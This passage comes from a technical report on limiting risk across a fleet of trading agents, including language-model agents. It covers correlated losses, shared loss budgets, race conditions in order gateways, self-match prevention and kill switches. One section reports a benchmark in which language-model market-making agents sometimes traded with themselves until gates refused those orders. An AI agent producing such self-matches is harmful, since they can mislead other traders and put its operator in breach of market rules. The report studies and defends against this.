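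These figures are more a reason for caution about r than an estimate of it. The questions came from a set built around popular misconceptions, which may make models err together more often than they would on market forecasts. The study also measured wrong answers, not profits, which depend as well on what an agent trades, how much it buys and when it sells. Agents 3 and 8 might share a mistaken view of interest rates and still have different results because one trades shares and the other bitcoin.

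Language models also tend to act alike in trading tasks. Wang and Saxena cite work in which the stock-price predictions of eight language models moved together. They also cite simulations by Ross and colleagues, in which traders based on language models read the same misleading commentary and mispriced an asset together. The more capable models acted more alike, so upgrading every agent to a better model could raise r. The three models that sold everything on Wang and Saxena's fake headline came from different suppliers. When a headline like that reaches agents that share a news feed, the correlation between them is close to 1, even if it was low the week before.

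The operator can estimate r from its own agents' daily results, but a short record gives only a rough estimate and may cover only a calm period. With 60 days of data, two unrelated agents can easily show a correlation anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most successful quantitative hedge funds, run by different firms, suffered losses that had seemed almost impossible from their statistics. Many were market-neutral, meaning that they bought some shares and bet against an equal value of others so that a general fall in the market should not hurt them. By the following week, the financial press was reporting losses of 5 to 30 per cent for the month.

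Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* simulates a simple strategy of the same type. Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. Khandani and Lo calculated its results with and without leverage of eight to one, which they judged realistic for the time.

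| | 7 August | 8 August | 9 August | 10 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without leverage | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| With 8:1 leverage | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |

The main stock and bond indices showed no unusual moves on the first two of those days. The strategy's three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, measured against its normal swings in 2006, and would be practically impossible if returns followed a bell curve.

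Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments elsewhere. Its sales pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then reached their own risk limits and sold too, which caused further losses. The rebound on Friday supports this explanation, because prices would probably not have recovered so fast if the shares had really lost their value.

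The authors call their account tentative and based on indirect evidence. Their follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), used transactions data and found signs of a brief sell-off on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August. It also concluded that market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew capital, starting on 8 August.

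Past data would not have revealed the danger, because the same simulated strategy showed no stress in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at other hedge funds. By 2007, far more money followed similar strategies, with more leverage. An operator's agents can likewise become more correlated without any change to their code when other traders crowd into the same positions.

The episode also complicates the case for loss limits. With the four leveraged results compounded, anyone who held from Tuesday to Friday lost about 7 per cent, while anyone who sold at Thursday's close lost 25 per cent. Nobody could know that evening whether prices would recover, and a fund with borrowed money might not have survived another day like Thursday. A limit that closes positions protects against the worst case but sometimes forces a sale at the lowest price. Later work has simulated the market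 crashes that many similar agents can cause when they sell at once.

To allow for such weeks, an operator can use crisis losses instead of everyday volatility. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) does this for a fund with two parts that share one maximum loss. It combines the worst one-year loss of each part using the formula for volatilities and the correlation of their losses in a crisis. Suppose an operator's rule-based agents could lose $60,000 at worst and its language-model agents $40,000. If the two groups' losses are uncorrelated, the combined figure is about $72,000, but with a crisis correlation of 0.8 it is about $95,000. The paper also cites US government bonds, which offset falls in shares for two decades but fell along with them in 2022.

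### Ways to divide the budget

The simplest method is to give every agent the same loss limit. It needs no estimate of correlation, and the operator can explain it in one sentence. But an agent that duplicates four others gets the same limit as one that does something different.

A more precise method measures each agent's contribution to the total risk. An agent's contribution is its own volatility multiplied by its correlation with the fleet's combined result, and the contributions add up to the combined volatility. Suppose agents A and B trade shares with a correlation of 0.9, agent C trades wheat and is uncorrelated with both, and each has a volatility of $10,000. The combined volatility is about $21,900, of which A and B contribute about $8,700 each and C about $4,600.

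If the operator wants each agent to contribute a third of the combined risk, the volatility of A and B has to fall to about $9,200 each, and C's can rise to $12,600. The combined risk stays the same, but the operator relies less on one bet. If a crisis then made wheat move with shares at a correlation of 0.9, the combined volatility would rise to about $30,000, slightly more than the $29,000 it would have reached if all three agents had equal volatility.

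This method matters most for hedges. For example, agent 6 has sold $90,000 of bitcoin futures against the $160,000 of bitcoin held by agents 7 to 10. If bitcoin's daily volatility is 3 per cent, the four holders contribute $4,800 to the bitcoin group's risk and agent 6 contributes minus $2,700, for a total of $2,100. If the four holders sold their bitcoin, agent 6 would have an unhedged bet on a falling price, so the control centre has to recalculate contributions whenever positions change.

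Multi-manager hedge funds adjust each team's share of capital according to its losses. Hedgeweek's *Millennium posts rare monthly loss amid index rebalancing trades* reports that Millennium can halve a team's buying power once it has lost 5 per cent and may dismiss a manager who has lost 7.5 per cent, though it makes exceptions. eFinancialCareers, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts these thresholds at $50 million and $75 million for a team with $1 billion. The rule leaves room for judgement. eFinancialCareers also describes a manager whose $2 billion was reduced to $1.5 billion as he fell out of favour, apparently before he had lost the $100 million that a strict reading of the rule would have allowed.

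An operator can program the same two stages for an agent. Suppose an agent with $100,000 is fully invested in shares. At a loss of $5,000, the control centre halves the agent's position to $47,500, and at a loss of $7,500 it sells the rest. After the halving, share prices have to fall another 5.3 per cent to reach the second limit, compared with 2.6 per cent if the position had stayed whole, which gives staff more time to find out what is wrong. But share prices also have to rise more than 10 per cent for the agent to recover its $5,000, so a good strategy with a run of bad luck may never return to full size.

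Between 15 and 20 per cent of people at the hedge fund Millennium leave each year, typically after a loss of more than 7.5 per cent, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by eFinancialCareers. Replacing a team is slow and expensive, whereas an operator can replace a software agent in minutes. Strict thresholds are therefore cheaper to apply to agents, but the ease of replacement also tempts operators to restart a losing strategy under a new name with a fresh loss allowance.

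Drawdown rules for each team do not stop teams from losing money at the same time. Hedgeweek reported that two of Millennium's best traders each lost hundreds of millions of dollars in the same February, both on bets about which shares would join or leave market indices. BNN Bloomberg's *Millennium shuts two trading pods in Asia, managers to leave* (2024) reported that Millennium shut two teams in Asia in August 2024, as markets swung sharply, but gave no figures for their results. Hedgeweek's *BlueCrest and Millennium closed pods amid market turmoil* linked a wave of closures to the rapid unwinding of trades financed with cheap yen. The closures included a Japanese government bond team at BlueCrest and a manager of industrial and energy shares in Houston, whose positions would have looked unrelated on a normal day.

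When many teams reach their thresholds together, the rule adds to the selling. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, raised this in a London speech, *Are we underestimating changes in financial markets?* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Multi-Manager Hedge Funds Pose Risks, BOE's Bailey Says* (2025), he saw signs of correlated activity among these funds and warned that they can make individual teams cut their positions rapidly under stress.

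A limit set as a multiple of current capital has a similar effect, because losses lower the limit and can force sales. *Understanding hedge fund leverage targeting and fire sales*, published by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, gives the example of a fund that keeps its assets at five times its capital. If the fund has assets of 100 and capital of 20, a 5 per cent loss on its assets leaves assets of 95 and capital of 15. It may now hold only 75, so it has to sell 20. A shared exposure limit that staff fix in dollars and revise once a month does not force such sales, but it lets leverage rise until the next revision.

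### Unused capacity and the shared limit

Suppose the operator described earlier, with ten agents at a volatility of $10,000 each, sets a shared daily loss limit of $100,000. If the agent limits must add up to no more than that, each agent gets $10,000. If results follow a bell curve, each agent would end about one day in six with a loss beyond its limit. If the ten agents were unrelated, at least one would exceed its limit on four days out of five. The operator would spend much of its time restarting agents that were working normally, even though the fleet's combined loss would almost never come near $100,000.

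With limits of $20,000 each, a single agent would pass its limit about one day in 44, and at least one of ten unrelated agents about one day in five. The agent limits now add up to $200,000, so they no longer protect the operator on their own, and everything depends on the shared limit. How often the fleet would end a day beyond $100,000 depends on r:

| Correlation r | Days that end beyond a $100,000 loss | Agent size that would make this about one day a year |
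|---|---|---|
| 0 | One in about 1,300 (five years of trading) | No reduction needed |
| 0.3 | One in 20 | 62% of present size |
| 0.9 | One in 7 | 40% of present size |

An operator who assumed the agents were unrelated would therefore expect the shared limit to stop the fleet once in five years. If r were 0.3, the limit would stop it about once a month. A limit the gateway checks all day would trip roughly twice as often as the table shows, because some losses recover before the close. Extreme days are also more common than a bell curve implies, as August 2007 showed. An r of 0.7 or more is a sensible assumption for agents that share a model and a news feed, unless a long record shows otherwise.

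The shared loss limit also has to leave room for a jump in prices. Suppose the operator with $1,000,000 can afford to lose $100,000 and wants to stay within that limit on a night when shares fall 7 per cent and bitcoin 20 per cent. Agents 1 to 5 hold $320,000 of shares and stock-index futures, and the net bitcoin position is $70,000, so the loss would be $36,400. But open orders to buy tend to fill when prices fall. If all of them filled, the fleet would have $380,000 in shares and $150,000 in bitcoin, and the loss could reach $56,600. To keep the total loss within $100,000, the control centre should therefore act when losses reach about $43,000. Cancelling open orders overnight would raise that trigger to about $63,000.

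Agent limits can reasonably add up to more than the shared limit, since unrelated agents seldom all need their full allowance on the same day. The gateway then has to keep an exact count of the remaining capacity, because two agents may try to use the same $10,000 at once.

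## Enforcing a shared limit while many agents send orders

### Two orders for the same capacity

Suppose an operator's shared exposure limit is $1,000,000 and its agents have used $900,000 of it. Agents A and B each try to buy $80,000 of shares at almost the same moment. A badly designed gateway might handle their orders like this:

| Time | What happens | Exposure on record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The gateway checks A's order and finds $100,000 free | $900,000 |
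| 2 ms | The gateway checks B's order and finds $100,000 free | $900,000 |
| 3 ms | Both orders go to the broker | $900,000 |
| 40 ms | The broker confirms A's order | $980,000 |
| 42 ms | The broker confirms B's order | $1,060,000 |

Both orders passed the check, but exposure is now $60,000 over the limit. If ten agents had sent such orders at once, total exposure could have reached $1,700,000.

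The fault arises because the gateway checks the limit at one moment and updates its record later. The longer the gap, the more orders can pass the check against an outdated record. A language-model agent that looked up the free capacity itself and then deliberated for four minutes would act on a badly outdated figure. The fault never appears in tests with a single agent. In live trading it is most likely when many agents react to the same news, which is also when the operator most needs the limit.

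*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) measured the same fault in a shared budget for language model calls. Three agents shared 60 units, and each made a call that cost 23. The program checked the remaining budget before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 trials, all three checks passed and the agents spent 69 units. When the program reserved the cost before each call, and let only one agent reserve at a time, no trial went over budget.

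Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 trials show how the fault works but not how often it would occur in practice. Khan also collected 110 reports from public software projects of overspending or missing budget controls and attributed 11 to this fault, although a second reader agreed only moderately with how Khan sorted the causes.

### Reserving capacity before sending an order

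To prevent the fault, the gateway has to check the limit and reserve the capacity in a single step, before it sends the order. Here is the same operator with a gateway that does this, starting with $900,000 in positions and no open orders:

| Event | Positions | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks to buy $80,000, and the gateway reserves it | $900,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| B asks to buy $80,000, and the gateway refuses | $900,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
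| $50,000 of A's order fills | $950,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| A asks to cancel the rest | $950,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| The broker confirms the cancellation | $950,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| B asks to buy $40,000, and the gateway reserves it | $950,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| The broker rejects B's order | $950,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

A's request to cancel its order does not free any capacity by itself, because the order can still fill until the broker confirms that it has ended. A sale also frees capacity only once it fills.

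Programmers enforce the single step with a lock, which makes every other order wait while the gateway updates its figures. The gateway should release the lock before it contacts the broker, because holding it through a 40-millisecond exchange would limit the whole fleet to 25 orders a second. Developers can also forget the lock when they change the program. Khan's remedy uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice. A correctly written lock in Python, a more common language, kept the agents within budget just as well.

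The gateway should reserve the most that an order could add to exposure. For an order with a maximum price, this is that price multiplied by the quantity. An order to buy at the market price has no maximum, so the gateway should add a margin, for example by reserving $81,600 for an $80,000 order. Sell orders can also add exposure. An agent that holds $50,000 of shares and has three open orders to sell $50,000 each would have a $100,000 short position if all three filled.

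Counting every open order in full can use up much of a shared limit, because some strategies place many orders and fill few. For this reason, one commenter on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) proposed rule for brokers that send orders to exchanges wanted to count only completed trades. The SEC rejected this in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), because exposure can build up very quickly in electronic markets. Brokers may discount open orders if a risk model supports it, but they have to keep checking the model's accuracy.

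Suppose an agent keeps $200,000 of buy orders open and a tenth of them normally fill. Reserving only $20,000 of the shared limit at the gateway would be enough on most days, but a sharp fall in prices could fill all $200,000 within seconds. Basing the reserve on calm days therefore weakens the limit in the conditions it is meant for.

### When nobody knows whether an order went through

Sometimes the venue's reply never arrives. *General REST API Information*, a guide for programmers from the crypto exchange Binance, explains that a request times out if the system that matches orders doesn't answer within 10 seconds. The order may still have succeeded, as it may have after an internal error at Binance. If the gateway treated a missing reply as a failure, it would free $80,000 of capacity while the order might still be live, and an agent that retried could buy twice.

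*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs language-model agents, handles the same uncertainty in budgets for computing resources. It releases a reservation only when it is certain that the operation never started. If the outcome stays unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the full reserved amount. A trading gateway that followed this rule would keep the $80,000 reserved while it checked the order's status with the exchange. It would also save each reservation to disk before sending the order. Otherwise, after a crash and restart, it would offer agents capacity that open orders had already taken.

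Asking the exchange whether an order exists gives a more reliable answer once the request has expired. Each trading request to Binance carries a timestamp and expires after five seconds unless the sender chooses another period, up to 60 seconds. A query one second after sending might miss an order still on its way, but a delayed request cannot become a live order after it expires.

Binance has a command that replaces an order by cancelling it and placing a new one. The cancellation can fail while the new order succeeds, leaving both orders live, so the gateway should reserve capacity for both until Binance confirms the cancellation.

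### Fixed slices of the limit

An operator can avoid a central count by dividing the limit in advance. The SEC gives the example of a broker that allows a customer $1,000,000 across five exchanges and sets a limit of $200,000 at each. The broker may not raise the limit at one exchange to use capacity left over at another. Orders at different exchanges therefore never draw on the same capacity, but agents that share one exchange's limit still need to reserve capacity within it.

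As with separate caps on the two crypto exchanges, splitting the limit leaves capacity idle, because an agent has to stop at its own share even when the others have barely used theirs. In Khan's experiment, splitting the 60 units three ways left each agent with 20. The program reserved a cautious 31 units per call, so none could make a call. With a budget of 100 units, all three could make one.

The shared budget with a lock also left money unused. It admitted only one agent because two reservations of 31 would have exceeded the budget of 60, even though two calls would have cost only 46. This is less of a problem for trading gateways, because the maximum cost of an order with a maximum price can be calculated exactly.

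| | Central reservation | Fixed slices |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every order waits for an answer from the central gateway | Only a local check |
| Idle capacity | What open orders hold but never use | Everything that agents leave unused in their slices |
| If the central gateway fails | No new orders, if the system fails closed | Each agent can continue within its slice |
| Changing an agent's share | Happens with each order | Staff have to shrink one slice before enlarging another |

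A gateway in the same data centre as the agents may add less than a millisecond of delay, while one on another continent can add a tenth of a second or more. Neither delay matters to a language-model agent, but the longer one would make the fastest rule-based strategies unworkable.

The two methods can be combined. The gateway could allocate $50,000 of the limit to each fast agent at a time, count it as used, and allocate more when the agent runs low. Slower agents would reserve capacity for each order. Before the gateway reallocates an agent's $50,000, that agent's local check has to confirm that it has released the capacity. If the gateway can't reach the local check, it must assume that the agent has used the full amount. Losing contact with a venue is harder to handle, because orders there may keep filling.

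### Reconciling the records of several venues

Even a perfect reservation system depends on outside reports. FIA calls a limit on intraday positions a "speed bump" because a firm trading through several channels struggles to get an accurate starting position in time. It recommends adding post-trade checks that use drop copies, which are reports a venue generates as trades happen, separately from its replies to the trading program. An operator can combine drop copies from several venues into one feed, although their content and format vary.

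Most differences between the gateway's record and the venue's are harmless and caused by delays. Suppose the gateway records an open order of $80,000, while the venue reports a new position of $30,000 and $50,000 still open. The total is the same, and the gateway has not yet received the report of the fill. But if the venue lists an open order that the gateway has already released, exposure is higher than recorded, and the gateway should add the order back at once.

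When a reservation has no matching order at the venue, the gateway should keep it until the venue confirms that the order has ended. Binance, for example, answers queries from three sources with different delays (the matching system, a server's memory and a database), so its list of orders may be slightly out of date. In general, the gateway should raise its recorded exposure on any evidence of an increase, but lower it only when it has proof that exposure has fallen.

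Differences between clocks can also make trades appear out of order. If exchange A's clock runs 300 milliseconds ahead of exchange B's, a purchase on A can appear to come after the hedge on B that followed it. The gateway should apply limits in the order it receives messages, and keep the exchanges' timestamps for later investigations. If the operator's clock fell more than five seconds behind, Binance would reject every trading request under the default settings, including requests to cancel.

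Enforcing a limit in dollars also requires exchange rates. A position of €200,000 is worth $220,000 at $1.10 to the euro and $230,000 at $1.15, so the fleet can exceed its limit without sending an order. When this happens, the gateway should refuse orders that add exposure but still allow those that reduce it. Crypto exchanges often price in stablecoins, tokens that are supposed to be worth one dollar. If a stablecoin slipped to 95 cents, a balance of 200,000 tokens would be worth $190,000. The control centre needs to use one source of rates for all venues so that it doesn't give the same holding two different values.

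### Hedges that a venue does not recognise

Suppose the operator had left only $20,000 on deposit for agent 6's $90,000 bitcoin hedge, and bitcoin rose 20 per cent. The four agents that hold $160,000 of bitcoin on the crypto exchanges would gain $32,000 and agent 6 would lose $18,000, so the operator would be $14,000 ahead. But agent 6 would have only $2,000 left on deposit, and the futures exchange would not count the gains on the crypto exchanges. Unless the operator sent more money in time, the futures exchange could close the hedge, and the operator's net stake in bitcoin would rise from $84,000 to $192,000.

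Some exchanges offer cross-margining, which lets profits in one asset support positions in another. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) distinguishes this from isolated margin, where traders deposit money separately for each asset. Cross-margining still works only within a single exchange.

An exchange can also close a hedge that is making money. Crypto traders often use perpetual futures, which have no expiry date. In a crash, some traders lose more than they deposited, and the exchange covers the shortfall from an insurance fund. If the fund runs out, the exchange forcibly closes profitable positions, a measure called auto-deleveraging. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that the exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes on 10 October 2025. Several other exchanges did the same during that crash. Exchanges that together handle more than 95 per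 cent of trading volume choose which positions to close by multiplying profit by leverage.

This ranking is bad for hedgers. If agent 6 held perpetual futures and bitcoin fell 30 per cent, its position would be $27,000 in profit and, if highly leveraged, could be among the first closed. Closing it would raise the operator's net stake from $49,000 to $112,000 during the crash. No reservation could prevent this, because the closure would not go through the gateway.

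An operator can set two limits on bitcoin, one on the net position and a higher one on the position that would remain if the largest hedge disappeared. When agents open a new hedged position, the gateway should reserve room under the limits for the full first side and count the second side as an offset only once it fills.

### Trades between an operator's own agents

Agents 7 and 8 both trade bitcoin on exchange A. Suppose agent 7 has an open order to sell $10,000 of bitcoin, and agent 8 reads an encouraging headline and sends an order to buy the same amount at the same price. The exchange may match the two orders. This is a self-match, a trade in which the same operator is both buyer and seller. The operator owns as much bitcoin as before but has paid $20 in fees, if the exchange charges each side 0.1 per cent.

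A self-match can raise a market-abuse question because other traders see a sale that changed nobody's holdings. Many self-matches can make a market look busier than it is. US law prohibits wash sales, in which someone deliberately arranges self-matches to create a false appearance of trading. FIA distinguishes these from accidental self-matches and from acceptable ones, where independent decision-makers in the same firm happen to trade with each other for separate business reasons.

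Accidental self-trades can also put a firm in breach of the rules. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, requires firms to look for and prevent a pattern of self-trades by one algorithm or by related ones (*Regulatory Notice 14-28*, 2014). It treats isolated self-trades as generally genuine and sets no numerical threshold for a pattern. FINRA presumes that algorithms within the smallest unit of a firm's internal controls are related, because the same people usually supervise them. A firm can challenge this presumption by showing, for example, that the algorithms have different supervisors or cannot share information.

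A single control centre makes that argument harder to defend, because the same staff oversee all ten agents. The notice covers FINRA's member firms and securities trading, so it does not directly bind a retail customer or someone who trades only bitcoin. Both still have good reason to keep self-matches rare, because an exchange may not be able to tell an accidental one from a wash trade.

Exchanges offer several ways to block a self-match. The table shows the effect of each when agent 7 has an open order to sell 0.10 bitcoin and agent 8 sends an order to buy 0.04 at the same price.

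| Option | Agent 7's sell order | Agent 8's buy order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the older order | Cancelled | Live for 0.04 |
| Cancel the new order | Live for 0.10 | Cancelled |
| Cancel both | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Reduce both by the overlap | Live for 0.06 | Cancelled |

The best choice depends on the agents. If agent 8's order is an urgent hedge, cancelling it to protect agent 7's older order would leave the operator exposed. Whichever option applies, the gateway has to release the capacity reserved for the blocked quantity, which Binance includes in its reply.

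An exchange can apply its self-match check to a whole firm, a group, an account or a single strategy. A check on each account misses self-matches between agents with separate accounts, so an operator who separates accounts for safety needs a check that covers the group or firm. Even that fails when two agents use different brokers, because their orders for the same share can meet on one exchange and neither broker has a record of both.

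The operator's gateway has the fleet's buy and sell orders, so before it passes a buy order, it can check for the fleet's open orders to sell the same product at that price or lower. It should do this in the same locked step as the reservation, or two opposing orders could pass at the same time. If the gateway is set to cancel the older order, it has to wait for the venue to confirm the cancellation before sending the new one.

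### How often language-model agents trade with themselves

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two current Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a simulated exchange. In one task, the agent had to buy 40 lots (units) cheaply. In the other, it had to act as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time without ever holding more than 30 lots in either direction. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the current prices, its own open orders, its fills and the reasons for any refused orders, and replied with new orders. In half the sessions, the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

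Some sessions had gates, which are checks that can refuse an order before it reaches the market. The gates refused any order that would trade with the agent's own open orders, was unusually large, or would put the agent's orders at a third price level on one side. In Sonnet's gated sessions, a cap also limited its total open orders on each side. The gates could also block new orders from an agent that cancelled too many orders.

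Neither model traded with itself in the buying task. As market makers, Haiku did so in 3 of 240 ungated sessions and Sonnet much more often:

| Sonnet 5.5 as market maker | Sessions with a self-match | Average two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|
| Task only, no gates | 10 of 30 | 22.9 lots |
| Task only, with gates | 0 of 30 | 18.1 lots |
| With reminder, no gates | 2 of 30 | 20.4 lots |
| With reminder, with gates | 0 of 30 | 18.7 lots |

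The gates refuse every order that would cause a self-match, so the zeros were inevitable. They refused 16 such orders from Sonnet. The reminder is a poor substitute for a gate. It reduced Sonnet's self-matches without a clear loss of trading, but Haiku traded 2.8 fewer lots per session with no detectable benefit.

Two-sided fills are the smaller of the quantities bought and sold, and they measure how much market making the agent completed. Across both sets of instructions, the gates reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15 per cent. Preventing self-matches probably accounted for less than half of this loss. Of Sonnet's 89 refused orders, 63 broke the limit on price levels, 16 would have been self-matches, and 9 exceeded the cap on total open orders. An operator who blocked only self-matches would probably lose far fewer fills, but Nandi and colleagues did not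 test that check alone. Logging the reason for every refusal would let an operator see which limits are preventing trades.

*TradeGauntlet* is a preprint about two models from one company in a simplified market. Nandi and colleagues excluded from their comparisons the 7 to 8 per cent of sessions that had unreadable replies. Each session had only one agent under test, so every self-match was an agent trading with itself. Sonnet traded with itself even though it received a list of its open orders before each decision. Agents 7 and 8 have no such list of each other's orders, so they could trade with each other at least as often, but the study has no data on pairs of agents.

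## Stopping every agent and starting again

When staff no longer trust an agent or the records behind its limits, checking single orders is not enough, and they have to stop that agent or the whole fleet. A stop button on the control centre's screen may trigger any of five actions, each of which leaves something in place.

| Action | What happens | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | The gateway or the venue refuses every new order | Positions, and open orders that can still fill |
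| Cancel open orders | The venue removes orders that have not filled | Positions, and an agent that can send new orders a moment later |
| Flatten positions | The gateway sells what the agents hold and buys back what they have sold short | Trading costs, and perhaps an unhedged position elsewhere |
| Revoke keys | The venue refuses every request made with that key | Positions, usually open orders, and no means of cancelling them with that key |
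| End the agent's process | The agent's program stops running | Positions, open orders, and any software that restarts the program automatically |

The gateway should block new orders from agent 7 before cancelling its open ones, because a faulty agent could otherwise replace the cancelled orders within milliseconds. Staff should revoke the exchange keys last, because the gateway needs the key for crypto exchange A to cancel the $50,000 of orders there. If someone has stolen a key, staff should revoke it at once and cancel the orders through the exchange's website or with a spare key.

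### Why ending the process can leave live orders

Agent 7 has $40,000 of open orders to buy bitcoin. Those orders are stored on exchange A's computers, so the exchange can fill them even when agent 7 isn't running. If staff ended the process and bitcoin then dropped, the agent's position could grow from $30,000 to $70,000 with no program left to manage it.

Many exchanges offer cancel on disconnect, which removes a customer's orders when the connection fails. CME Group, the largest US futures exchange company, describes its version in *Cancel on Disconnect*. The customer's program sends a signal, called a heartbeat, at an interval the customer chooses. If CME receives nothing for longer than that interval, it sends a test message. If it has still received nothing by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and cancels the orders. With a 30-second heartbeat, this takes about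 a minute.

CME cancels a program's orders if it crashes but leaves them in the market after a clean logout, such as when staff shut the program down properly. CME Group's *Pre-Trade Risk Management* lists a separate setting for clean logouts, "Cancel on Conclusion".

An order gateway creates another gap because it holds the connection to the exchange. If agent 5 crashes, the gateway keeps sending heartbeats, and CME has no reason to cancel the agent's orders. Likewise, according to FIA, brokers typically cannot pass a customer's disconnection on to the exchange, so the customer has to contact the broker to cancel the orders by hand.

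The gateway therefore needs its own heartbeat check. Each agent sends it a heartbeat every few seconds, and when two are missing, the gateway blocks that agent and cancels its orders. In a language-model agent, the program around the model should send the heartbeat, because the model may take minutes to make a decision. The gateway then needs a separate alarm for when the program is running but the model has stopped responding.

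### Cancels that fire without a command

Crypto exchanges commonly offer a timed cancel, also known as a dead man's switch. The operator's software starts a countdown at the exchange and must keep renewing it. If the countdown runs out, the exchange cancels the orders. Kraken's *Cancel All Orders After X* recommends a 60-second countdown renewed every 15 to 30 seconds, so that a brief network fault doesn't cancel the orders. Binance's *Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (TRADE)*, which covers its futures, gives the example of a 120-second countdown renewed every 30 seconds.

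Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* describes the rule at another US futures exchange, which cancels orders if it receives no messages for two heartbeat intervals of at least five seconds each.

| Venue | Time from failure to cancellation | Orders that survive |
|---|---|---|
| CME Group futures | About two heartbeat intervals | Good-till-cancel and good-till-date orders |
| Cboe futures | Two heartbeat intervals, so at least 10 seconds | The same types, unless the customer has chosen to include them |
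| Kraken spot market | 30 to 60 seconds with the recommended settings | None |
| Binance futures | 90 to 120 seconds with the settings in the example | Orders in any contract that has no countdown of its own |

A good-till-cancel order can stay live for days, until it fills or someone cancels it, and a good-till-date order also expires on a set date. If agent 5's $20,000 order were of either type, it would stay live after a disconnection at CME. An operator can avoid this by letting agents send only orders that expire at the end of the day.

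CME's cancellation also fails entirely if the connection drops during the period before the market opens when nobody can cancel orders. The customer then has to wait for that period to end and cancel the orders another way.

Binance's countdown covers one contract at a time, so an agent that trades 12 contracts needs 12 countdowns. On Kraken, a countdown that has fired stays off until the operator starts a new one, so a program that reconnects and resumes trading has no protection unless it starts the countdown before its first order. Polymarket's *Set Auto-Cancel* describes the same behaviour on a prediction market, with a cap of ten triggers a day. Chainstack, which provides access to blockchains, documents the same cap for the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. An operator with a poor connection could use up ten triggers by noon and have no timed cancel for the rest of the day.

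Most of these tools cancel orders but don't block new ones. But TMX's *Cancel on Disconnect* says that the Toronto exchange also stops accepting orders on the affected connection. Binance's *Set Auto-Cancel All Open Orders (Kill-Switch) Config (TRADE)* describes a similar block for options that lasts until the next heartbeat arrives or someone turns the feature off. A program that restarts itself and resumes its heartbeats would therefore lift this block without a person deciding to.

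The gateway itself should send each renewal of Kraken's countdown, and only after checking that it is still receiving prices and fills. If a separate program renewed the countdown every 15 seconds, it would keep doing so while the gateway was frozen, and the orders would stay live.

### Kill switches at the exchange

Exchanges also provide kill switches that a person triggers. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, the exchange blocks new orders in less than a second, but cancelling existing orders may take longer. The switch also cancels good-till-cancel orders, which stay in place after a disconnection. CME does not cancel orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. It also does not cancel mass quotes, the bulk lists of buying and selling prices that market makers post.

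After the kill, the affected customer can send only the messages that keep the connection alive, so it cannot send an order to reduce a position. If staff used this switch on agents 5 and 6, the operator would still have $100,000 of stock-index futures and $90,000 of bitcoin futures sold short, and could not trade either through those connections until someone lifted the kill. FIA says a kill switch may allow orders that reduce risk, but CME's does not.

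Under Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, cancelling open orders is optional, so staff who block new orders without also cancelling the existing ones leave them live. The block also ends when the exchange restarts its system for the next trading session.

A mass cancel removes many orders with one request but doesn't stop agents from placing new ones. HashKey Global's *Batch cancel Futures Open Orders* describes two limits on mass cancels at that crypto exchange. Each request covers at most 200 orders, so cancelling an agent's 450 orders takes three requests. A request made with the main account's key doesn't cancel orders in the sub-accounts, so an operator who has given each agent its own account has to send requests for every account.

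FIA treats the kill switch as a last resort that may even be redundant where the trader, the broker and the exchange all check orders adequately. Few operators of language-model agents can assume that all those checks are adequate, given the gaps Wang and Saxena found in published agents. But FIA's position is still a good reason to block agents at the operator's own gateway first and use the exchange's switch only if the gateway fails. The gateway can block all ten agents and still let staff send a hedge.

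### A stop sequence for the ten agents

Suppose a risk officer stops every agent on the ordinary afternoon shown earlier, with $140,000 of orders open at four venues. The times below are example targets for an operator with a good connection.

| Time | Step | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The gateway refuses new orders from all ten agents and discards any that are waiting | The gateway's log shows no agent's order leaving after this moment |
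| 0.1 seconds | The gateway asks all four venues at once to cancel every open order, and stops renewing timed cancels | Each venue acknowledges the request |
| 3 seconds | The gateway asks each venue for its list of open orders | Each venue returns an empty list |
| 5 seconds | The gateway repeats the request to any venue that has not confirmed, and staff open that venue's website or call it | The venue returns an empty list, or its staff confirm by phone |
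| 10 seconds | The gateway collects fills and positions from each venue | The positions match the gateway's record once it has added late fills |
| 2 minutes | The risk officer decides which positions to keep, hedge or flatten | The control centre records the decision and the officer's name |
| 10 minutes | Staff save the logs and the agents' memories, then end the processes | No agent is connected to the gateway |

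An order may fill while the cancel request is in transit, in which case CME replies that it is too late to cancel. The acknowledgement of the request therefore doesn't prove that the orders have been cancelled, so the gateway retrieves the list of open orders and then the fills. A cancel request, unlike a buy order, is safe to repeat.

FIA recommends that exchanges provide a way to view and cancel orders that doesn't depend on the trading system. CME Group's *FirmSoft User Help System* describes one that also lists recent fills. Staff should practise logging in to each venue's equivalent so that they don't have to look for a password during an emergency.

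### What each second costs

The loss during a delay is

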